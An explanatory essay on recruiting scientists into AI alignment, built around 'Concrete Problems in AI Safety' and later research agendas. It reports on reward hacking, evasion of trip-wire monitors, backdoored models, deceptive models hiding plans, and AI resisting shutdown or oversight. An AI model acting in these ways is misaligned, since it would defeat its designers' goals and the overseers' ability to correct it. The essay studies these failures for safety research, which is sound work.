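# Recruiting scientists into AI alignment work without requiring belief in catastrophic risk

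## What does it mean to recruit scientists without asking them to believe in catastrophe?

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue what their designers and users intend, including when the systems are hard to check. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that helps to fund this research, writes in *The Alignment Project* that the aim is for systems to "reliably act as we intend them to". This is difficult because engineers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the system something they can measure, and it gets good at that. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a content recommender. Its makers want it to benefit users, but instead of defining "benefit" they measure the time people spend on the platform. Posts that make people angry or anxious then score well, as long as they hold attention.

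Other failures are harder to spot. Levine also imagines a tool that proves inequalities and returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician meant. A tired mathematician might well use that proof. As people give AI systems longer and more specialised tasks, more of the output is work that nobody has the time or knowledge to check.

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes very large, possibly irreversible harm, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control. The usual worry is that alignment fails in a system too capable for people to correct. The International AI Safety Report 2026 ties loss of control to systems that can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Levine describes a slower route, "gradual disempowerment",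 in which firms and governments hand decisions to systems they do not understand because rivals that do so would otherwise outcompete them. Eventually AI agents make up most of these institutions, which may then stop serving human interests.

Someone can care a lot about recommenders and proof tools and still think talk of extinction is silly. Many capable scientists find the catastrophic case speculative. The psychologist Pinker (2026) separates "AI safety" from "AI doom" in the subtitle of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, found that people who had never thought about how AI could lead to extinction assumed by default that it would not. Hobbhahn thought this understandable, and admitted to reacting the same way when somebody claims, without a detailed mechanism, that fertiliser or nuclear power plants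 will end civilisation. Plenty of researchers do take the possibility of AI catastrophe seriously. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". But anyone recruiting scientists into alignment work will meet many who do not take it seriously, and has to decide what to say to them.

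### Two letters to the same physicist

Problem-first recruitment means inviting researchers to work on a stated technical problem without asking them to hold any belief about catastrophic risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is the best-known early statement of this approach. Risk-first recruitment means arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe and then inviting researchers to help prevent it.

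Imagine a physicist who studies how magnets lose their magnetism when they get hot. Her main tool is renormalisation, a way of working out which small-scale details of a material still matter when one looks at it from further away. An alignment researcher who favours the risk-first approach might write to her like this (both letters are invented):

> Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything, and nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals we intend. If one of these systems ends up with other goals and we can't switch it off, humanity could end. I think the chance is at least one in twenty. Hardly anyone with your training works on this. Will you read the enclosed argument and, if it persuades you, help?

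A colleague who favours the problem-first approach might send this instead:

> You know how to tell which details of a material you can ignore at large scales, and how much error that introduces. We can read every number inside a neural network, but we can't do either of those things for it. Our current methods pick out patterns that look meaningful, with no bound on the error. I enclose a small network and a page on what we have tried. Can you derive an error bound for this network?

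Both letters could lead her to the same calculation, but they differ in what she has to accept first. To act on the risk-first letter, she has to accept that the companies may succeed, that the system may end up with aims nobody intended, that people may fail to correct it, and that a physicist could do something about it. She doesn't have to think catastrophe is likely. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. But she does have to take the probability seriously enough to use it in such an estimate. To act on the problem-first letter, she only has to find the question well posed and worth her time.

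Recruiters send versions of both. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician's post on the forum LessWrong, describes telling colleagues about the danger and pointing them to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The writer counts about 20 acquaintances who now put the chance of doom above 5% as a result. Yet the same writer calls recruiting mathematicians to alignment work "much more of a stretch goal", and mainly hopes to keep them from joining the leading AI companies without having heard the argument. A recruiter who starts with the risk therefore has to convince people of the danger and then persuade them to change their work. Not requiring the belief removes the first step, but the physicist still has to stop working on magnets.

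On the problem-first side, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls on physicists to bring renormalisation to interpretability, which is research on what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Apart Research, an organisation that runs research hackathons, held one for physicists in July 2025. Its announcement, *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, lists five problem areas, including why large networks generalise as well as they do and what limits one can prove on a system's behaviour. The organisers call their approach "problem first", but they mean something narrower, that participants should start from the AI problem and not from a favourite piece of physics.

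The writer of a problem-first letter may be very worried about catastrophe. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and promptly announced that he was moving from mathematics into AI safety. Gowers reports that he did so partly because he feared AI could kill everyone and partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. In December 2026, *Time* ran his article *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026). That headline could make a mathematician who has never thought about extinction feel invited.

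### Three ways to answer "why do you want this?"

Suppose the problem-first letter interests the physicist, and she writes back to ask why anybody wants this error bound and why they are asking her for it. Jared Kaplan, then an assistant professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, anticipated a similar question in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, May 24, 2016* (2016). He thought physicists might wonder why a recruiter had come to them when computer science departments were full of people already closer to the subject. The recruiter can give three rather different answers, each of which amounts to a different version of the strategy.

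In the silent version, the recruiter never mentions catastrophe. The recruiter might say instead that banks and hospitals are starting to rely on these networks and nobody can tell them when the networks will fail, which is true and a good reason to want the bound. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute took a similar approach when it announced its *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, a programme of about six weeks in late 2025. The announcement opens with how little anyone understands about how neural networks learn, and how hard that makes it to assess "the downside risks of rapid adoption of AI". A mathematician could take "downside risks" to mean bad medical advice, mass unemployment or human extinction, and attend in any of those cases.

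One objection to silence is that it isn't candid, at least when the recruiter privately has catastrophe in mind. The physicist may resent it if she later learns the recruiter's real purpose. And if she believes the bound is for hospitals, she will pick her next problem with hospitals in mind, not the risk that concerns the recruiter.

In the optional version, the recruiter mentions catastrophe but lets the scientist decide whether to believe in it: "I'm afraid we will lose control of systems like this. You needn't agree with me to work on the bound." Levine's survey for mathematicians comes close to this. Levine opens with the sentence "Artificial intelligence threatens to outrun human understanding and control", names gradual disempowerment among the most alarming risks, and states that the survey's purpose is to recruit. The mathematics that follows is sorted by field, so a logician or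 a probabilist can turn straight to the relevant section. One open problem concerns Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. If the theorem's hypothesis has a proof with a given number of symbols, how long might the shortest proof of its conclusion have to be? A logician can work on that while thinking AI is completely harmless. Besides technical skill, Levine wants readers to have a habit of asking which theorems would do humanity the most good, but that doesn't require expecting a catastrophe.

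UK AISI takes much the same approach as a funder. In *Our priority research areas*, it says it wants to fund work on the risks from misaligned AI systems, which pursue something other than what people intend. It divides the subject into "discipline-specific questions" and suggests that researchers skip to their own field. Its stated test for a proposal is whether the project addresses the challenge of stopping AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt to, or of designing systems that do not attempt such actions.

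Gowers is a good example of someone this version can reach. Tsimerman was setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a US organisation that will develop methods for quantifying the risks of AI (Hemmadi, 2026), and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed despite being less concerned about extinction than Tsimerman, and gave uncertainty about how concerned to be as a reason. Dividing scientists into believers and sceptics leaves out people in this position, and there may be many of them. Gowers also joined before thinking seriously about the risk, and took the appointment as the occasion to start reading about it properly.

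It is hard to accuse a recruiter who says all this openly of concealment. But with the optional version, some scientists will stop reading at the word "extinction", which starting from the problem was largely meant to avoid. Others will skip the alarming paragraph and go straight to the theorem, so they will have about as much guidance in choosing their next problem as the silent version would have given them.

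In the broad version, the recruiter defines "AI safety" so widely that catastrophe is one topic among many. The recruiter tells the physicist that AI safety includes her error bound, along with noisy data, privacy and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model), and that some people in the field also study extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for such a definition, partly because they think tying safety to existential risk may shut out researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They want AI safety to sit alongside older safety work in fields such as aviation and medicine.

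Nobody conceals anything under the broad definition, since it openly includes catastrophe. But it provides no way to tell when work fails to address catastrophe. If a paper on mislabelled training images counts as AI safety whether or not it has any bearing on catastrophe, the field can grow for years, with every new member doing honest and useful research, while the number of people working on catastrophic risk stays the same. Someone recruiting scientists to prevent a catastrophe would consider that a failure, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh presumably would not, because they do not treat catastrophe as the measure of the field.

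The strength of each objection therefore depends on the version. The objection about honesty is serious when recruiters say nothing about catastrophe, but weak against Levine. The objection that "safety" has come to mean everything applies most to the broad definition, and mostly doesn't apply to a funder that asks each applicant to address one of two stated challenges.

### Drift and the on-target share

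The worry common to all three versions is that research done under the name of alignment or safety will drift toward problems with little bearing on catastrophic risk. This can happen without bad faith. Suppose the physicist derives her bound for the small network. To an alignment researcher, the obvious next step is to try it on a large language model that can act on its own. But a colleague has a network that classifies galaxies, the data are clean, and the bound works very well there. She writes three good papers on galaxies and mentions AI safety in the introduction to each. Drift can also happen at the very start. Hobbhahn noticed that academics who asked how they could contribute were often more interested in describing their existing topic so that it sounded like AI safety than in substantially changing their research.

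The on-target share is the fraction of recruits whose work bears on catastrophic risk, whatever they believe about that risk. For example, a physicist who thinks the extinction argument is nonsense is on target if a bound she proves helps people catch a dangerous system. Recruits who worry about extinction are still off target if their papers would make no difference to it.

Some made-up numbers show why people can look at the same recruiting drive and disagree about whether it worked. Say a risk-first campaign brings in 10 scientists, 8 of them on target, and a problem-first campaign with the same budget brings in 50, of whom 15 are on target. The on-target share has dropped from 80% to 30%, which looks terrible. The number of people doing relevant work has nearly doubled, which looks excellent. Which of these matters more depends on the other 35. If they cost the field nothing, the problem-first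 campaign is plainly better. They probably cost something, though. They apply for the same grants and take up the time of the same few experienced supervisors, and new students look at what they publish and conclude that this is what alignment research is. The problem-first campaign gains 7 relevant researchers and also takes on 33 more irrelevant ones than its rival, so it comes out ahead only if those 33 do less damage than the 7 do good. (This treats all relevant researchers as equally useful, which they won't be.)

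Real figures of this kind are hard to find. One can count recruits, but working out the share whose research bears on catastrophe requires a judgment about relevance, and people who expect a sudden loss of control will judge this differently from people who expect gradual disempowerment. Still, for someone who cares about catastrophic risk, whether problem-first recruitment is a good idea depends on whether it adds more useful work than it dilutes.

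## What did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" propose in 2016, and how was it received?

Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, watched all four symposia on AI research that the White House held in 2016. Researchers there often insisted that the talks stick to short-term issues, and they did not want to discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But when they described their own work, they kept bringing up control, transparency and bias, which would matter for advanced systems too. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Conn (2016) used this puzzle to open an interview with Amodei about the paper he had just published.

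Public debate at the time was largely about superintelligence, the subject and title of a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many AI researchers had little patience for the topic. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which announced the paper, mentions that many machine learning researchers had wondered, more practically, how much safety research anyone could do yet.

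AI researchers may also have been somewhat embarrassed to talk about powerful AI. Amodei and several colleagues went on to start the AI company Anthropic. In a much later conversation among its co-founders, one who came from physics recalls that AI researchers seemed "psychologically damaged by the AI winter", a slump in funding and confidence after early promises about AI had failed. To worry about safety, researchers had to believe that AI could become very powerful, and they had learned not to say such things.

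### Accidents instead of superintelligence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) offered researchers a way to discuss safety without discussing superintelligence. Its six authors worked at Google Brain (a deep learning group at Google), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They acknowledged that talk of AI accidents had mostly concerned extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective. But they wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation.

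"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The definition covers harm of any size, from a broken vase to the end of humanity, but excludes harm that somebody intends. The paper listed privacy, fairness, security and deliberate abuse as related subjects that deserved work of their own.

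The case for working on the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* depended on the belief that AI systems would act with more autonomy in more complicated settings. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described the problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Someone who expected AI to stay roughly as it was in 2016 would have had much less reason to work on them. But a machine learning researcher could easily believe in more autonomous robots without believing in superintelligence.

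"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" falls somewhere between the silent and optional versions of problem-first recruitment described earlier. The authors cite Bostrom, call the people who worry about superintelligence the "futurist community", and expect their own approach to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. They also admit that the risk of larger accidents is hard to gauge. But a reader can't tell from the paper how worried any of them were.

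### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Most of the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The rule that computes the reward is the objective function. The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong: the designer wrote down the wrong objective, the right objective was impractical to evaluate often, or the system learned badly despite having the right objective. It illustrates these problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

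Two of the five problems, including negative side effects, come from a wrong objective. If a robot earns points only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, because its objective doesn't include the vase.

The other is reward hacking, or scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If a designer notices that cleaner offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues argued that these failures have general causes. The robot can observe the office only through imperfect sensors, so its reward has to depend on what it sees, not on how clean the office is. A measure that normally correlates with success often stops doing so once a system optimises it hard. A sufficiently capable system could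 also tamper with the hardware that computes its reward.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed about ten possible defences against reward hacking, along with their weaknesses. Capping the reward stops a system from pursuing enormous rewards, but a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can still close its eyes. Designers could also plant a "trip wire", a deliberate weakness that they monitor, and stop the robot if it exploits the weakness. However, a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire and cheat somewhere else.

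Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when judging its work correctly takes too much time or effort to do often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away candy wrappers but not mobile phones. It could get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but Amodei remarked in the interview Conn published that nobody would sell such a robot. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed letting a system see its true reward only occasionally and learn to predict it from signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. As a very simple first experiment, it suggested revealing the reward in a random 10% of attempts at a standard control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and checking whether the system learned almost as quickly as it would if the reward were revealed every time.

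The last two problems concern learning. Safe exploration means trying new actions without doing something disastrous. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can program some precautions by hand, such as an override that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when they can list everything that might go wrong, but such a list is much harder to write for a system that runs a power grid. Safe exploration was arguably already the most studied of the five problems, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly summarised existing work on it.

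Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the situations it meets in use. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use chemicals too harsh for an office. If its training included no pets, it may try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that would often perform well on new data and would detect when they were performing badly.

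One standard method for this is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new setting. If an input $x$ has probability $p_0(x)$ in training and $p^*(x)$ in use, each training example gets the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. Suppose 1% of a speech recogniser's training recordings are noisy, but half of the recordings it processes in use are. Each noisy training example then counts 0.5/0.01 = 50 times. The estimate of the recogniser's performance in use then depends heavily on a handful of recordings, so it may be far off. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both settings, which nobody can check without labelled data from the new one. If the assumption is false, the system can fail without anyone noticing.

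### Why penalising change is harder than it looks

The side-effects problem shows best what the authors meant by concrete. Since nobody can list every kind of vase, they considered penalising change in general. Let $s_0$ be the state of the room at the start, $s_t$ the state now, and $d$ some measure of the distance between two states. The robot's score is then

$$\text{task reward} - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0),$$

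where $\lambda$ sets how much change costs.

Suppose delivering the box earns 10 points, and going straight through the vase saves time worth another half point. Let $d$ be the number of objects that have moved or broken, with one point subtracted for each. Without the penalty, the robot scores 10.5 by going through the vase and 10 by going around it. With the penalty, going through loses two points (the box has moved and the vase has broken) and scores 8.5, while going around loses one point and scores 9. The robot therefore goes around, even though the penalty doesn't mention vases.

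Suppose someone rearranges five chairs for a meeting. The robot loses five points, although it has done nothing, because five objects are no longer where they started. It can regain the points by putting the chairs back, or avoid losing them by locking the door before anyone arrives. Because the formula penalises all change, whoever or whatever causes it, the robot has a reason to resist other people's actions and even natural changes.

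An obvious fix is to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Let $s_t^{\text{null}}$ be the state that a passive robot would have left behind. The penalty becomes $\lambda\, d(s_t, s_t^{\text{null}})$. The chairs move in both cases, so they add no penalty. Locking the door to keep the chairs in place is now penalized, because they would have moved if the robot had done nothing. Breaking the vase is still penalized, because only the robot would break it. This is an improvement, and a researcher might enjoy the problem.

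But doing nothing isn't always harmless. If the robot is carrying a heavy box and stops all its motors, it may drop the box on somebody's foot. The baseline would then include the injured foot, and the robot would incur a penalty for leaving the foot unhurt. The paper suggests replacing the passive robot with one that follows a policy known to be safe, if clumsy, and improving from there. Someone then has to supply a safe policy for every situation the robot might meet, which is much of the original problem.

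The measure of distance is also a problem. A spinning fan changes constantly if the description of the room records the angle of its blades, and not at all if it records only that the fan is on. Counting objects, as in the example above, treats a moved chair and a broken vase as equally bad. A better measure would have to reflect which changes people mind, but penalising change in general was meant to avoid having to specify that. Some side effects are also good. A robot that puts out a fire changes the room much more than one that stands and watches, and Amodei and colleagues noted that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

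"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising a robot's influence, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to spill it. Empowerment, an existing measure of influence, is the maximum amount of information that an agent's possible actions could convey about the future state of its surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, since the agent can either press it or not, while someone writing down everything the agent does counts as a huge amount of influence. A naive penalty could also give the robot a reason to smash a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

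"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed starting with a simulated room containing a block to move and many vases, rearranged at random for every attempt so that the system could not memorise a route. A graduate student could have set this up in 2016 and tested which penalties for side effects worked. Until then, the field had offered few such projects to researchers who wanted to run experiments.

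### A middle space, and who approved of it

In the interview, Amodei described "a middle space" between two bodies of work. Machine learning papers already dealt with parts of the subject, but they were scattered, often tied to one application, and mostly written before the recent advances in neural networks. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing from outside machine learning, had warned about AI smarter than humans. Amodei found them thought-provoking but wanted, for the time being, to stick to the kinds of systems people were building. His examples were a speech recogniser that did very well on clear, unaccented American speech and terribly on anything else, and Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas.

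The press liked the approach. MIT Technology Review wrote that Google was trying to "carve out a middle way". Boing Boing's *Cataloging the problems facing AI researchers* (2016) likened the list to a cross between a parenting manual and a management book. Amodei had expected more stories about killer robots and was a little surprised.

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, approved of the paper even though he had criticised discussions of AI danger as too vague for scientists to engage with. "It's the right people asking the right questions," he told MIT Technology Review. Amodei quoted this remark in the interview but left out the next one, "As for the right answers—time will tell." Etzioni thought the scenarios were specific enough for real research but wasn't sure that the experiments would be of practical use.

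Liking the paper did not mean sharing the worry behind it. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a 2018 blog post, quotes a press report in which Etzioni calls the idea that we should start worrying about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. This is a success of a sort for problem-first recruitment, because Etzioni could endorse the research agenda without conceding anything about superintelligence.

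People concerned about long-term safety also welcomed the paper. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) called it a "milestone" and said its problems were relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. This was a friendly review, since Krakovna was writing for the Future of Life Institute and had given detailed feedback on the paper. Amodei said in the interview that the wider long-term safety community had also reacted well. He thought many of the dangers they described were instances of the paper's five problems, especially side effects and reward hacking, in a system more powerful than people.

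He called his disagreement with that community "more tactical". He did not rule out the extreme scenarios and was glad somebody was thinking about them. But he wanted problems where researchers could run a test, see which part of the prediction failed, and try again. He hoped that work on today's problems would "start to shed light on the longer-term issues". If people worked on reward hacking and side effects in the right way, he expected the results to be highly relevant to the long-term community's fears.

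"In the right way" is an important condition, and the interview doesn't explain it. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of his views, Amodei made a stronger claim a year later, that the research most valuable for AI safety also has substantial value for solving problems today. Even if that is true, most research that is useful today could still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A recruiter who leaves catastrophe out of the pitch needs a fair amount of that research to help prevent one.

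Amodei also reported that since he joined OpenAI, several people, both new to machine learning and experienced, had told him they wanted to work on these topics. That is encouraging, but he was describing the response to his own paper two months after it came out, and he had just moved to an organisation founded partly to make AI safe. He said he had met nobody who thought such problems should go unstudied. Seth Baum, a risk researcher who interviewed him and hoped such problems could reconcile the two camps, suspected that indifference would be the bigger obstacle. When Baum had raised social impacts with fellow engineers, they had listened politely and told him to get back to work.

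The authors had worked for this reception. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one speaker, evidently Chris Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Few people took safety seriously, so the plan was to collect problems that researchers already considered reasonable, many from existing literature, and find credible authors at several institutions. Olah talked to some 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He now thinks the paper succeeded as "a consensus-building exercise" but that its problems are "not really the right problems".

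Problems picked partly because sceptical colleagues will find them reasonable are unlikely to be exactly the ones that matter most for catastrophe. Picking them this way may still have been right in 2016, because a better list that nobody at Google Brain would support might have recruited no one.

### Was the list too technical?

Researchers concerned with the harm that AI systems already do raised a different objection. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the five problems to real incidents and examined how well the 2016 vocabulary explained what had happened. They concluded that the vocabulary was too narrowly technical.

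Their example for safe exploration is an Uber self-driving test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber was driving cars on public roads to collect data for its algorithms, so this was fairly literally exploration. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and press reports concentrated on that failure. But the car was still in testing, and everyone involved should have expected it to fail sometimes, which is why Uber had put a human operator in it. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior on trips, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board "they rarely did so". The board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

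Uber had an oversight mechanism but hardly used it. Better exploration methods might have saved the woman's life, but so might a manager who checked the recordings. Nothing in the list of five problems would lead a researcher to consider the manager's role. Raji and Dobbe want safety researchers to study how companies build, test and maintain their systems, and to consult the people affected.

They also object to measuring safety against what the designer intended, since the designer's intentions may be the problem. They cite a lawsuit against Netflix over the private viewing records it exposed in a contest to improve its recommendations. The company gained from the contest while its subscribers bore the risk. If a company knowingly accepts a harm to other people, the harm is expected, so it isn't an accident as the 2016 paper uses the term.

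The Uber case is a good argument that the list is incomplete, but a weaker one against having such a list, since the software did fail and Amodei and colleagues had said that their methods would not replace extensive testing. The list's narrowness is also part of its appeal to recruits, because a physicist can try to prove a limit on how badly a learning system will explore but can't do much about how Uber is managed. People who worry about catastrophe also have reason to take the criticism seriously, because an AI company might install an excellent monitor for dangerous behaviour and then have nobody read the alerts.

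### The lists that followed

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also co-wrote its best-known successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It divides machine learning (ML) safety into four areas: robustness (withstanding rare events and attacks), monitoring (detecting hazards), alignment (dealing with objectives that are hard to specify), and systemic safety (using machine learning against wider dangers to AI systems, such as cyberattacks).

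The biggest change from 2016 was the attention to people who mean harm. Amodei and colleagues had left attackers mostly to other researchers, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues made them central to robustness and included them in monitoring. They also asked for ways to find functions hidden inside a model. In their example, a face recognition system that controls access to a building has a backdoor. The system works normally until an intruder wears a particular piece of jewellery, and then it lets the intruder in.

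"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) was also more open about large-scale danger than "Concrete Problems". It defined its subject as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are rare events with very large consequences. The paper warned against working too long on a convenient simplification. Much research on attacks assumed that an attacker could alter an image only slightly, within a mathematically defined limit. But a malicious program can get past a detector without looking almost identical to a harmless one.

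Even so, the 2021 list left a good deal out. In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the list was for an academic audience, much of which "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post covers many of the same areas for readers who do care about existential risk. For example, the academic version argues for honesty, meaning that a model asserts only what it believes, because the people monitoring a model need an accurate impression of what it knows, while the post's reason is that a deceptive model could hide its plans until people could no longer stop it. The post also has a full entry on "power-averseness", training models not to gain more power than they need, which the two writers say only a handful of people were working on. For every area, they list criticisms and consider whether progress would also make AI more capable in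 general.

The two documents show how much a problem-first list can depend on its audience. An academic who read only the first could do excellent work on honesty without considering a model that conceals its plans, and so might design different tests.

More recent research agendas are more open about their concern with advanced AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Filan (2025) discusses with one of its authors in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, names artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its title. It organises its research around misuse, where a person does harm with AI, and misalignment. It explicitly assumes that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI need not stop improving when it reaches human ability. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had deliberately avoided relying on an assumption of this kind.

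*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) changed the format of such lists by labelling each problem with who should work on it and what kind of gap it represents. One entry is about how developers can make measures such as machine unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model, durable enough to rely on. It assigns the problem to developers' own safety teams, researchers on such measures and safety engineers, and classes the gap as a lack of consensus. Other entries list risk management experts alongside machine learning researchers, which goes some way towards the broader view that Raji and Dobbe wanted.

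Governments now organise this kind of work too. Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of an international meeting in May 2026 and builds on a first edition from the year before. It is as much a guide for funders as an invitation to scientists, because Singapore organised the meeting to encourage public and private investment in safety research, so that the research keeps pace with advances in AI capabilities.

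## Can a research problem be worth solving on every view of the risk?

Oren Etzioni approved of the 2016 list of problems and also regarded worry about superintelligence as a fringe concern. He could consistently hold both views if the following argument is sound:

1. Some research problems matter for the AI systems people use today.
2. The same problems matter for future systems that could cause a catastrophe.
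3. So people who disagree about the catastrophe can work on these problems together.

Seth Baum, the risk researcher who interviewed Amodei about the list, made a version of this argument in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He divided AI experts into "presentists", who want to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want to focus on the radically transformative AI that might come later. The two camps were getting on badly. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, had called warnings about superintelligent machines a "distraction" from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into software. Many futurists, as Baum described them, start from the principle that all lives count equally. They reason that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small chance that AI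 kills everyone outweighs nearly any present problem, including software that gets black defendants longer sentences. Baum noted the irony that people object to racial bias because of the same principle.

Baum suggested that both camps could support "timeless" technical research, which would make AI of any period more beneficial, and gave *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the example. Baum's evidence that both camps did support it was fairly thin, since it was only Amodei's remark in the interview that people on both sides had praised the paper.

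Baum also wanted to replace the division between presentists and futurists with one between people who develop AI for the good of society ("societalists") and people who develop it for its own sake ("intellectualists"). Presentists and futurists could then unite as societalists. Some problem-first recruits don't fit this plan, because they may not be societalists. The physicist from the earlier example may derive her error bound simply because it is a good problem, without caring much about present or future systems. That makes her easy to recruit, but she has no particular reason to stay when a better problem comes along.

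### When are two problems the same problem?

Much of the 2016 list clearly matters today, whatever one thinks about extinction. For example, a self-driving car that learned to drive on dry roads has to cope with rain. Some other problems had little practical importance in 2016. Hardly anyone then needed to catch a system lying about a subject it understood far better than the people checking it, though that need has grown since.

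The same problems may also matter for catastrophe, but that is harder to judge. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave a reason to think they do in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). A car is safe while it stays within certain limits, such as being on the road and not overheating, and humanity likewise survives only while certain conditions hold. In both cases, the mathematical task is to keep a changing system out of a forbidden set of states, so a good theory of one might help with the other.

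But the two tasks can demand very different standards. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, imagined AI systems carrying out some operation a million times, where any one of them might lead to extinction. To be even 55% confident that none does, we would need to be 99.99994% confident about each, because

$$0.9999994^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.55.$$

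At 99.99% for each operation, a rate that would please most software companies, the chance of getting through all million is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. (Both figures treat the operations as independent.) A researcher who raises reliability from 99% to 99.99% has therefore greatly helped present products but may have done almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. The same method may go further with more work, or the remaining improvement may need a different kind of method, such as a mathematical proof, in which case the two problems had little in common except their name.

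Problems in AI ethics and AI safety sometimes resemble each other mostly in vocabulary. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) pairs accountability, a topic in AI ethics, with scalable oversight, because both concern reliable human supervision of complex systems. If a bank's software refused someone a loan, appointing an officer to hear appeals would make the bank more accountable, but it wouldn't help anyone supervise a system whose reasoning the officer couldn't follow. The paper also pairs transparency with interpretability, which seems a closer match, because the refused borrower and the alignment researcher both want to know why the model produced its output.

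Critch's more basic doubt is that making each AI system do what its owner intends, though useful today, would leave the main danger in place if catastrophe comes from the combined effects of many systems with different owners. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch says that extinction is most likely to happen this way, with the effects building up as pollution does. Critch compares this to a medical appointment that ends in a large bill nobody wanted because the doctor's office, the insurer and the patient could each have checked the insurance and none of them did, so nobody in particular is to blame.

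### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

Even if a problem matters both today and for preventing catastrophe, collaboration between people who disagree about the danger also depends on how well they can work together without a shared reason, as judges often must.

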